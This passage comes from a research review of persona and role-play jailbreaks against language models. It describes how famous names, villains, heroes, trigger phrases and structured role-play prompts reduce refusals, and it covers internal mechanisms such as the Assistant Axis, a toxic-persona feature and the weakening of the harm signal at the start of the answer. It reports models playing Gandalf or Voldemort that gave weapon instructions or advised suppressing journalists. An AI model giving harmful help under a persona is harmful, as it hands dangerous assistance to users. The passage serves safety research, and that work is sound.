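| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 96% |

The plain description, with no famous name, made the model more toxic than named dictators did on average. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) also reports significantly more toxicity from unnamed negative personas, such as "a nasty person". These results suggest that names are not always more effective than descriptions.

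The same experiment shows that a name alone can make the model's answers reflect a character's reputation. Among male politicians, average toxicity ranged from 0.13 for Nelson Mandela to 0.35 for Richard Nixon, although the prompts were otherwise identical. Deshpande and colleagues also asked an earlier OpenAI model how likely each persona was to be "bad", and its answers correlated at 0.7 with the toxicity of each persona's responses.

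These results are consistent with those from Singh's untrained model, in which the generic role was as damaging as the named ones. They don't show whether named characters resist moral-reward training better than generic roles, because GPT-3.5 had no version with such training. The two studies also measured different outcomes. A toxicity tool might rate a dictator's speech as mild if it is cruel but polite, whereas "a bad person" invites insults. The named personas were also real people, whose reputations may affect a model differently from those of fictional characters.

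### Heroes, villains and harmful requests

Giving a model a villain's name does not guarantee villainous behaviour. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Average fidelity to the character was 3.21 for the paragons, 3.14 for the flawed characters, 2.71 for the egoists and 2.62 for the villains. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with crude aggression.

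Deceit and manipulation are Varys's main traits, yet his prompt still made Gemma's choices much worse. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Yi and colleagues asked for convincing dialogue, which a model has to invent, while Singh's model only had to pick a manipulative action from a list.

Playing a hero can also make a model less safe. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 copies of Llama-3-8B, each on the dialogue of a different character. The average refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 98.5 to 74.8 percent. Models trained on more villainous characters lost more safety, but in the paper's opening example, a model playing Po, the good-natured hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful tone to justify harmful help. These models were given additional training rather than a prompt, and even training on harmless data can weaken refusals,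 so the characters may account for only part of the decline.

In a small 2026 experiment that tested heroes and villains through prompts, an independent tester first asked a range of models which five famous characters they most identified with. The most common answers were Socrates and Data, the android from *Star Trek*. Ministral-8B, a small open model from Mistral, included Hannibal Lecter about half the time, but never when asked simply to name five famous people.

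The tester suspected that Lecter would be an unusually effective jailbreak for this model, but found that he was not. Mistral's models would play almost any character, and many characters made them more harmful.

To measure this, the tester used 30 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, and scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. Each persona prompt was a short passage in the user message, and only the character changed between prompts. The tester also read a sample of the high-scoring responses to check that the harmful content was real and not just theatrical.

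Two newer Mistral models were much safer than Ministral-8B on plain requests but no safer when given a persona. Without a persona, Ministral-8B refused 77 percent of the requests and had a harm score of 0.17, while Mistral Small from March 2026 and Mistral Medium 3.5 from May refused 93 to 97 percent and scored 0.03 to 0.04. With personas, harm scores for all the Mistral models rose to between 0.45 and 0.51.

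Five models from other developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Granite-4.1-8B, Gemma-4-26B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B) were tested in the same way. Their scores with personas averaged about 0.04, and the highest was 0.17, for Qwen3-8B playing cartoon villains. Most of these models did play the characters, so adopting a famous persona did not by itself lead to harmful compliance.

Villains raised the harm score most, followed by morally ambiguous characters and then heroes. This order suggests that a character's values affect the model's answers. But heroes such as Gandalf, Dumbledore and Hermione Granger could also raise the score above that for plain requests, and one Mistral model playing Gandalf gave usable instructions for making a weapon. A model that had only adopted Gandalf's values should have refused, so the heroes' results suggest that taking on a role also weakens refusals in these models.

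The experiment included no invented names or unnamed roles, so it cannot show whether fame had any effect. It used only 30 requests and one way of introducing each character, so the smaller differences between characters are uncertain. The tester describes the work as small and purely observational. The difference between Mistral's models and the others is too large to dismiss for those reasons, but a difference between developers' models does not isolate the effect of a name.

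## How a character's name can change a model's conduct

Any effect a character's name has on a model's conduct must come from what the model learned about the character in training, because the name itself contains no instruction to behave badly. The most developed explanation is persona selection. On this account, a chat model continues text in the voice of some character, safety training makes the assistant persona the usual one, and the model uses the prompt as evidence about which character is speaking.

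### From many characters to one assistant

What someone says next in a novel, an interview or a forum argument depends on who they are, so a model that learns to predict such text in pretraining has to represent the speaker in some way. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) had a pretrained version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a story about Linda, who asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. He gives her a lukewarm reference. A plausible continuation depends on what he wants and what she doesn't know. Marks and colleagues compare the pretrained model to an author who has to understand many characters, which they call personas.

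*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a developer can turn such a model into a rudimentary chatbot without further training. The developer places a short script before the user's message, with a description of a helpful assistant and some sample dialogue, and the model continues the script with what such an assistant would probably say. But the user's messages become part of the same script, so they can add to the assistant's description or overwrite it, and lead the model into a role its designers never intended. The available roles depend largely on the characters in the training text. For example, a suitable conversation can produce a rejected lover because love triangles are common in fiction.

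Shanahan and colleagues concentrate on models before reinforcement learning, which leaves out much of safety training. Marks and colleagues extend the account to finished products. They propose that later training refines the assistant persona, but the model still plays characters. On this view, each training example is evidence about what the assistant is like, so rewarding an answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give it.

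This helps explain a result that surprised researchers. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests also began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious, so the examples were evidence of a malicious assistant. Training on the same code did not have this broad effect when each request openly asked for insecure code. Writing insecure code on request is weak evidence about the programmer's character. If training had only taught the models to write bad code, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

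Marks and colleagues, who published their account on a blog of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, say they are unsure how complete it is. They leave open whether a model might have goals of its own, separate from those of its characters. Shanahan and colleagues reject the popular version of that idea, in which a jailbreak exposes the model's true self. In their view, a jailbreak only replaces one character with another.

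### The prompt as evidence about the speaker

Shanahan and colleagues explain the process with the game of 20 questions. The person answering picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot in that role doesn't need to pick one, because it only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits, but if asked to generate that reply again, it may name a different one that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues say a model's character works similarly. At each point many characters are consistent with the conversation so far, and every further exchange rules some of them out.

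A famous name could quickly narrow the range of characters a model might play. Many characters might fit the description of a gruff ship's cook, including kind ones and an assistant putting on a voice, but very few would fit the name Long John Silver. A direct instruction to override the model's rules is weaker evidence that the speaker has changed, because it addresses the assistant and leaves the assistant to reply.

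Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a name changed a model's behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had only seen this behaviour described, never demonstrated. However, Pangolin was an invented assistant with one harmless habit. A television villain's name would have to make the model adopt a whole set of values despite its safety training.

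### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how the account could produce the pattern in Singh's 30-scenario experiment. In a simplified case, only two characters could be speaking, the assistant and an amoral schemer. The prior odds are the odds, before the attack is added, that the schemer is speaking. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the attack prompt would be if the schemer were about to speak than if the assistant were.

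posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

All the numbers below are invented, on the assumption that moral-reward training lowers the schemer's prior odds from 1:9 to 1:9,999 without changing the likelihood ratios.

| Prompt | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the schemer at prior odds of 1 to 9 | Chance of the schemer at prior odds of 1 to 9,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 100 to 1 | 92% | 1% |
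| Generic role | 300 to 1 | 97% | 3% |
| Famous name | 10,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 50% |

The override raises the odds from 1:9 to 100:9, a probability of about 92 percent. After training, the same override gives odds of 100:9,999, or about 1 percent.

Before training, all the prompts succeed almost every time. The famous name is 100 times stronger than the override as evidence, but the difference barely shows because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Training reveals the difference by making the schemer so unlikely at the outset that only the strongest evidence can make him likely again. Singh's results fit this pattern, since Varys stood out from the override and the generic role only after moral-reward training.

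The match is not evidence for the account, because the numbers were chosen after the fact to reproduce the results. Other assumptions would fit equally well. For instance, training might leave the prior odds unchanged but teach the model that an assistant often receives overrides and unnamed roles and carries on as before. That would lower the likelihood ratios for those prompts alone.

The calculation suggests two tests. If an override and a generic role were independent pieces of evidence, their ratios would multiply to 30,000 to 1, and together they would bring back the schemer in the trained model 75 percent of the time, more often than the famous name does. Stronger training should also eventually make the name fail. At prior odds of 1 to 999,999, the name would bring back the schemer only 1 percent of the time. If a famous name kept working however strong the training became, something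 other than this simple updating would have to explain it.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can also look for personas inside a model. A model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation direction is a line through the space of these lists along which some property varies. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates the assistant from other characters. They studied Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 2 27B, the model Singh used most.

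The researchers began with 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and demon. For each role they wrote five system messages and asked the model 240 questions under each, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They collected another 1,200 answers from the model as the default assistant. After discarding answers in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the activations for each role and for the default assistant. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles the model fully adopted. A model's position on this axis indicates how much its internal state resembles that of the default assistant.

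The axis seems to reflect a real division and not just the way Lu and colleagues calculated it. They also applied a standard statistical method to the roles alone, to find the main way they differ. In all three models this produced a similar direction, with evaluators and consultants near one end and ghosts, bards and tricksters near the other. The default assistant was almost at the extreme of the professional end.

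The axis also appears to exist before safety training. Lu and colleagues had models that were only pretrained complete a sentence about their job. When the researchers added the axis to the models' activations, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This supports the claim that safety training built the assistant out of characters that the model already had.

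Lu and colleagues tested jailbreaks with 1,100 pairs of a system message and a harmful question. Each system message described a persona likely to comply, such as an extremist. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received the questions alone. The researchers then steered the models towards the assistant by adding the assistant direction to the activations while the model was writing. This made harmful answers much less common, and the models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the assistant made harmful answers slightly more common, and in a separate test it made models more likely to take on the identity of a role. When asked for its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own, but when steered away from the assistant it said it was Alex Carter, a software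 developer with over a decade of experience.

These steering results show that changing the activations changes the model's behaviour, but they do not prove that persona jailbreaks work by moving a model along the axis. Steering a model towards its most helpful and harmless state might reduce harmful answers whatever their cause, and the researchers tested it only on persona jailbreaks.

In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma each answer an unrelated question in one of the 275 roles, and measured how far the role had moved the model from the assistant's end. They then asked a harmful question. The further a role had moved the model, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant's end. This evidence is correlational,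 and the character mattered as well as the distance. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon produced more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant persona seems to make bad conduct possible, and the new character's values then affect whether it happens.

One finding fits the 20-questions picture less well. In long conversations, a model's position on the axis depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. If evidence about the speaker built up steadily, earlier messages should have counted for more. But the users' messages depended on the earlier conversation, which may therefore have had an indirect effect.

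### A feature for toxic characters

OpenAI researchers found a more specific internal sign of bad characters in GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-4o on bad advice in narrow areas such as car maintenance, which made the copies malicious in unrelated conversations. They examined the copies with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They searched its 2.1 million features for ones that had become more active.

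The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the malicious copies made them less malicious, so the feature can cause bad behaviour.

The feature's link to jailbreaks is correlational. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 prompts from the collection by Shen and colleagues and had another model pick out those that described a transgressive persona in detail. They then tested how well the strength of the feature distinguished these persona jailbreaks from other prompts. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random persona jailbreak activates the feature more than a random prompt from the comparison group. A score of 0.5 is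 chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.96 against harmless instructions and 0.93 against other jailbreaks.

The second figure may be less informative than it looks. Wang and colleagues call all 15,000 prompts jailbreaks, but fewer than a tenth of the prompts Shen and colleagues gathered were marked as jailbreaks. If the two teams used the same data, most of the "other jailbreaks" were probably ordinary prompts, which would be easier to distinguish from persona jailbreaks. The labels also covered only transgressive personas, so the feature may respond to how nasty a description is as much as to the presence of a character. The test only classified prompts, so it does not show whether GPT-4o complied with them.

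The same study offers slight evidence that a jailbreak persona can become a known character. After OpenAI's o3-mini was rewarded for incorrect advice, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned personas other than ChatGPT, including DAN. By then, the name had probably entered the training text along with what people had written about it.

### Training a character into a model

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when a prompt calls on a bad character that a model has learned. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on everyday questions about health, careers and cars, with answers that GPT-5 had written in the manner of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant. They then sent 100 malicious requests in a framing that matched the character. They counted a response as a success only if it gave usable help,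 such as working code or steps to follow.

These prompts succeeded 0 to 1 percent of the time before the training and 45 to 81 percent afterwards. The prompts had not changed, so the training caused the difference. The character may not explain all of it, however, because the additional training may itself have weakened refusals. The hallucinating models' rates of 72 and 81 percent may also be too high, because those models had learned to make things up with confidence and the automated judge could have accepted some invented instructions as usable.

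Another version of the experiment addresses part of this problem. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples in which a short trigger phrase preceded a question and the answer was in the bad character, and on 500 in which the same questions had no trigger and received good answers. Without the trigger, the models refused 92 to 97 percent of harmful requests. With the trigger and a matching prompt, they gave usable help 44 to 95 percent of the time. The idea of identity anchoring is that a famous name can also switch a model's conduct, but here the researchers had deliberately trained the models to link the phrase to the character.

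Su and colleagues also measured persona vectors, which Anthropic describes as patterns of activity in a model's network that control its character traits. Successful jailbreaks showed strong activity along the "evil" vector, while failed direct requests did not. Su and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They measured the vectors from the responses, and a malicious response might activate the "evil" vector regardless of why the model wrote it.

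None of this internal evidence isolates the effect of a famous name. Lu and colleagues used types of character, Wang and colleagues grouped all transgressive personas together, and Su and colleagues trained traits into models. A researcher could test the effect on Gemma by measuring how far the model moves along the Assistant Axis when otherwise identical prompts ask it to play Varys, a schemer with an invented name, or an unnamed schemer.

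### Bad acting and bad conduct

Yi and colleagues' results on villain role-play seem to count against persona selection. If a name could make a model adopt a villain persona it already had, models should play villains well, but they portrayed characters less faithfully as the characters became less moral. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages the deceit and selfishness these roles require. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked near the top of a general chatbot leaderboard but 16th of 18 at playing villains.

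Fidelity scores, however, measure acting rather than conduct. The judge in that study deducted points whenever a character spoke or behaved inconsistently with its description, and a villain can do that without becoming any nicer. In one scene, two scheming rulers from a fantasy series meet outside a tower. Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and physical threats, and the judge deducted 16 points, largely because they should have been more calculating. GLM-4.6 wrote a subtle battle of wits and lost 8 points. Claude's version was the poorer performance, but open threats are not better conduct than quiet manipulation. The low scores show that safety training makes villains less convincing, but not that a model playing one will behave well.

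Berczi, Kim and colleagues measured depth and value drift separately in Personascope, a set of tests they released in June 2026 as a work in progress. The depth score reflects whether a model claims to be the character and keeps doing so when the user asks it to step out of the role. The value drift score mainly reflects whether the model stops refusing harmful requests and gives worse answers to moral questions. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows scores for GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books.

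| How the model received the persona | Depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Additional training | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The bare name in the system message | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| The name with an instruction to speak and answer in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All these versions would introduce themselves as Voldemort, but they behaved very differently. A model can evidently adopt a villain's identity without much of his conduct. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the model with biographical examples refused, while the one with the full instruction recommended turning the public against them.

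The bare-name result is the most relevant to identity anchoring. One short sentence with Voldemort's name was enough to make the model adopt the identity firmly, but value drift was less than a third of what it was when the prompt also told the model to stay in character. Three other wordings that included such an instruction gave similarly high drift, from 0.56 to 0.66. The instruction seems to have made the model act on the identity it had adopted from the name. Singh's Varys prompt included a name, such an instruction and an amoral creed, so the name may not have been enough on its own. Berczi and colleagues did not test the instruction with an unnamed villain, which would have shown how much the name added to it. Their comparison also used small samples and covered only one model and one character.

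Marie Curie served as a harmless comparison. Models adopted her identity deeply and their values barely drifted, as one would expect if they took on a character's values along with the name. The Mistral models that became more harmful when they played heroes did not fit this pattern.

Across all models, characters and methods, Berczi and colleagues found no high levels of value drift without deep adoption of the persona. This fits the idea that a change of character comes before a change in conduct. But in every test they tried to give the model a persona, so the results provide little evidence about direct overrides, which might change conduct while the model still speaks as the assistant.

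Even a model that had deeply adopted a villain's persona did not comply with every request. In one long conversation, GPT-4.1 was given the full Voldemort instruction but still refused to answer a question about dangerous chemicals on the third turn. By the ninth turn, it was giving advice on suppressing the press.

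## Why a model can recognise harm and still comply

A role-play jailbreak often states the harmful request openly within a story. The model might fail to recognise the harm because the story makes the request look innocent, or it might recognise the harm and comply anyway because the story weakens the link between recognition and refusal. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation, although the internal measurements come from small open models.

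In this section, a model "recognises" harm if its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, or if its written reasoning mentions the harm. Neither implies that the model understands harm as a person would.

### The parts of a role-play prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts to place around a harmful request. Each gives the model a profession: threat analyst, military intelligence officer, historian of security breaches, or member of a team that tests defences by imitating attackers. None uses a famous character or a villain. The researchers divided each prompt into three parts:

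- The persona comes first and tells the model who it is and what its assignment is.
- The scenario surrounds the request and presents it as an event in the story.
- The closing instructions follow the request and set the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

They tested all eight combinations of these parts without changing the wording or order of the parts they kept. In the main analysis, they sent 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A response counted as harmful compliance only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful goal.

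| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
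| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

Used alone, the persona raised harmful compliance by 3.7 percentage points, the scenario by 5.4 and the closing instructions by 12.5. If these effects added up, the complete prompt would produce harmful compliance about 35 percent of the time, less than half the measured rate. The scenario and the closing instructions each increase the other's effect. Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 39.4 points, and adding closing instructions to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 46.5.

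A persona alone did little here, but it had a larger effect when combined with the other parts. Adding it raised harmful compliance by 31.2 points over the scenario alone, 24.5 over the closing instructions alone and 14.4 over the two combined. Any two parts together brought harmful compliance above 50 percent. One plausible reason is that each part supplies something the others lack. A job title gives the model no particular reason to discuss the request, and a scenario without a task doesn't specify what to write.

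The closing instructions also turned some non-refusals into usable help. Prompts that combined the scenario with the persona had almost the same refusal rate as prompts that combined it with the closing instructions, but harmful compliance was 15 points higher with the closing instructions. In at least two of the four prompts, the closing instructions also set aside real-world rules or ethics, which makes them partly a direct override. The complete prompts therefore combine fiction with an order, as DAN and Singh's Varys prompt did, so their success can't be attributed to the fiction alone.

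These percentages depend on AI judges, and no independent human audit covers the final labels. In an expanded analysis that included Qwen3-14B, the judges marked 9,302 of 58,496 responses as uncertain. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated the effects if every response marked uncertain or "neither" had the least favourable label. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions would still contribute 9.9 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario would contribute 17.9. But the persona's contribution to the complete prompt could range from −26.5 to 46.3 points, and the extra effect of combining the scenario with the instructions could disappear. Errors that one-sided are unlikely, but the persona's effect is the least certain of the three.

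### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Finding out whether role-play hides the harm from a model requires a measure of harmfulness that is separate from refusal. Earlier studies often treated the two as one, on the assumption that a model refuses because a single internal signal marks the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, pulled them apart in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with seven or eight billion parameters. (This is a different team from the one that trained models on the dialogue of Po and other characters.)

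Zhao and colleagues' method depends on how a chat model receives a message. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After the user's last token, the software adds a few formatting tokens that mark the end of the message and the start of the answer. The activations at these tokens can reflect everything that came before. When they removed the formatting tokens, Llama 3's refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 96.0 to 58.9 percent, and the other two models also refused less. This suggests that much of the refusal formed after the models had read the whole request.

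The researchers compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last formatting token. The most informative cases were the models' mistakes, in which a model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the last formatting token they resembled those for harmless requests it had accepted. When a model refused a harmless request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for other harmless requests, but by the last formatting token they resembled those for refused requests.

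To test whether these differences affect behaviour, the researchers extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the last formatting token. They then asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions represent different things.

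To see what happens during a successful jailbreak, Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness measure as a detector and counted how many of the successful prompts it still classified as harmful.

| Type of jailbreak | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made template around the request | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Optimised string of characters after the request | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
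| Request reworded to be persuasive | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

In most of these cases, the models complied even though their activations still marked the prompt as harmful. The main exception was persuasion, which often made the prompt register as harmless, at least on the Llama models, probably because it rewrites the request itself while a template leaves it intact. Role-play that states the request openly should behave more like a template, though Qwen2's result shows that templates can also make a harmful prompt register as harmless.

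The detector averages a model's activations for known harmful requests and for known harmless ones, then checks which average a new prompt is closer to. Zhao and colleagues chose the midpoint as the cut-off for convenience, and another cut-off would change the percentages. However, the separation also appeared when they trained models on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models then accepted new harmful requests, but the harmfulness measure barely moved.

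### From the request to the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues looked for the same separation in their role-play prompts. For each harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, but without the harmful goal. They averaged the model's activations over the harmful requests and subtracted the average over the benign ones. The result, which they call the harmful-benign contrast, is a list of numbers with a length and a direction.

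They measured the contrast over the tokens of the request and again over the formatting tokens that introduce the answer. They did this for plain requests, which gave a reference contrast r, and for the same requests inside a role-play prompt, which gave a contrast δ. The score is the projection of δ on r, relative to the size of r:

ρ = (δ · r) / (‖r‖² + ε)

Here δ · r is the dot product of the two contrasts, ‖r‖ is the length of the reference, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A score near 1 means the contrast is about as strong along the original direction as it was without role-play, while a score near 0 means almost none of it remains along that direction.

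The score can fall because the contrast shrinks or because it changes direction. For Llama on AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the answer was 0.287 times its original length, and its cosine with the original direction was 0.470 (1 would mean no change in direction). The product of these is about 0.13, but the reported score is 0.14 because the researchers calculated it for each layer before averaging. At the request, the contrast was 0.991 times its original length and the cosine was 0.809, which gives a product of 0.80.

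The researchers then took the harmful requests that each model refused when asked plainly, and grouped them by whether role-play reversed the refusal. The table shows the range across Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 on AdvBench, with values averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers.

| Effect of role-play | Score at the request | Score where the answer begins |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal reversed | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
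| Refusal held | 0.74–0.83 | 0.26–0.30 |

Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation. The "safety relay" is the proposed link from a model's internal distinction between harmful and benign requests to its decision to refuse. The scores at the request were similar whether or not the model went on to refuse, but they differed at the start of the answer. Even when the refusal held, role-play removed about 70 percent of the contrast at the start of the answer, so a weakened contrast did not always mean compliance. On HarmBench, the values at the start of the answer were also lower for reversed refusals (0.17 to 0.25) than for those that held (0.35 to 0.40).

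Some of the difference between the two positions follows from how these models work. They process text from left to right, so the closing instructions cannot affect activations at the earlier request, and the contrast there would survive whatever the model later did with it. The persona and the start of the scenario come before the request and could have weakened the contrast, but mostly did not. The comparison between reversed and held refusals is stronger evidence because it uses the same position in both groups.

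That comparison has its own weakness because few refusals held. With the threat-analyst prompt, Llama still refused only four of the 457 AdvBench requests in the comparison, and Gemma refused none. The researchers repeated the analysis with one shared reference for both groups, leaving out prompts under which few refusals held, and the gap remained in all three models. Qwen3 can't be compared because none of its refusals held.

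The plain prompts for Llama and Qwen also had a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked, which might have affected the scores. Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either case. Nobody independently checked the benign counterparts, so they could also have introduced errors. Chowdhury and colleagues found one that was still harmful and another that was malformed. A smaller average contrast also doesn't prove that the model has lost information about harm, since the information could remain in a form this score doesn't capture.

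### Restoring refusal

If the weakened contrast contributes to compliance, putting it back should restore refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on requests where role-play had turned a refusal into compliance. They left the prompt unchanged and added the missing difference, r − δ, to the activations at the start of the answer. With the best settings on AdvBench, Llama refused 100 percent of these requests under all four role-play prompts, Gemma refused 92 to 100 percent, and Qwen2.5 refused 71 to 100 percent. When they did the opposite and removed the contrast from plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8 percent of them.

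The edits show that activations at the start of the answer can control refusal. They are weaker evidence that role-play succeeds by reducing this contrast. The researchers used the same requests to calculate and test the edit, and these are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength. On AdvBench, the best results for the three models required adding 1.5 to 3 times the missing difference, which pushed the activations beyond where they would have been without role-play. In Qwen3, the edit raised refusal by 99.2 points under one prompt and by 0.2 under another.

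In a later experiment, the researchers used one set of harmful requests to measure the average change in activations when they added the scenario to the closing instructions. They then steered each model's activations in the opposite direction on 258 other AdvBench requests. Harmful compliance fell by 71.7 points in Gemma, 54.5 in Llama, 36.5 in Qwen2.5 and 13.2 in Qwen3.

The same steering also raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The researchers calculated the direction from harmful requests alone, most of which the models refused without the scenario. The direction could therefore represent refusal in general and contain little information about which requests the models should refuse. Steering of this kind can explain part of a model's behaviour, but as a defence it would make Gemma nearly useless for role-play.

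Steering against the persona had much less effect. With the complete prompt, it reduced harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and made almost no difference in either Qwen model. This agrees with the behavioural results, in which the persona added least to the complete prompt.

### The scenario heads in Llama

Chowdhury and colleagues then looked for the components that carry the scenario's effect. They used only Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt about testing defences, without its persona, and concentrated on attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each request, they recorded the heads' outputs at the start of the answer with and without the scenario. They then ran the prompt with the scenario but replaced the heads' outputs with those recorded without it.

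Replacing three selected heads in a single layer reduced harmful compliance on the 258 requests by 56.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6) and raised refusal by 62.8 points. Replacing either of two random groups of three heads from the same layer did not reduce harmful compliance, and one of these replacements increased it by 16.3 points. A third random group included one of the selected heads, and replacing it reduced harmful compliance by 37.2 points, which suggests that this head accounts for much of the reduction.

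Unlike the steering, this replacement changed the refusal rate for benign requests by at most 0.4 points. But there was little useful behaviour for it to damage, because even before the replacement only 14.3 percent of answers to benign requests under this prompt were useful, and 57.4 percent were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant.

The heads also do not control compliance on their own. When the researchers took the heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario and inserted them into a prompt without it, harmful compliance rose by only 20.5 points. Other parts of the model must also respond to the scenario, or the effect of the heads' outputs must depend on the rest of the prompt.

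It is still unclear what the heads detect. To test whether they distinguish acting out an activity from analysing it, the researchers swapped head outputs between prompts that asked for acting and prompts that asked for analysis. The swaps reduced harmful compliance by 43.8 to 59.4 points, as expected if the heads make that distinction. But swaps between differently worded requests for analysis, which should have had no effect, changed harmful compliance by −12.5 and +25.0 points. The heads therefore respond to something in the wording that may not be the fiction.

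The closing instructions seem to work through other components. The most influential was a feed-forward module, which transforms the activations at each token separately. Replacing its output in one layer reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing three attention heads two layers later reduced it by 29.5. The module's effect remained the same when the researchers restored those heads to their original outputs, which is evidence against their suspicion that the module acts through the heads.

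Chowdhury and colleagues therefore identified several components that influence refusal, but no complete pathway from the story to the answer. They also did not show that the scenario heads work by weakening the harmful-benign contrast, so the heads and the measured contrast may involve different processes. At least 230 of the 258 requests had already appeared in earlier analyses that could have guided the choice of components.

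### Justifications in written reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives researchers another way to check whether they recognise harm. *Knowing-but-Doing* (Qin, Lian and colleagues, 2026) examined this reasoning in models playing fictional characters. It reports a failure in which a model notes that a request is harmful, finds a justification and proceeds.

Qin and colleagues built their benchmark, MD-Trace, from 80 of the characters that Yi and colleagues had sorted into paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains, taking 20 from each group. They matched every character with five harmful tasks that suited its abilities and story, then rewrote each task as a scene for that character, keeping the harmful goal, which gave 400 cases. The tasks came from a collection of prompts that already used persuasion, such as appeals to logic or authority.

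Qwen3-32B complied with 57.9 percent of the tasks when it had no role, 16.0 percent when it played a paragon and 86.0 percent when it played a villain. The tasks assigned to paragons and those assigned to villains had the same success rate, 60.0 percent, when the model had no role, so task difficulty does not explain the gap. When the researchers swapped the two sets of tasks, the villains still complied far more often than the paragons.

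Most of the villains' effect came from the character rather than the rewritten scene. Giving Qwen3-32B a villain's role with the original task raised compliance from 57.9 to 89.9 percent, and the rewritten scene then lowered it slightly. In tests by Chowdhury and colleagues, a professional persona on its own added only 3.7 points. Those professionals had no wicked values for the model to adopt, and the plain requests contained no persuasion, so the finding that a persona alone does little may not extend to villains or to requests that are already persuasive.

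To classify the reasoning, Qin and colleagues borrowed the psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people do harm while continuing to think of themselves as moral. It lists eight ways of doing so:

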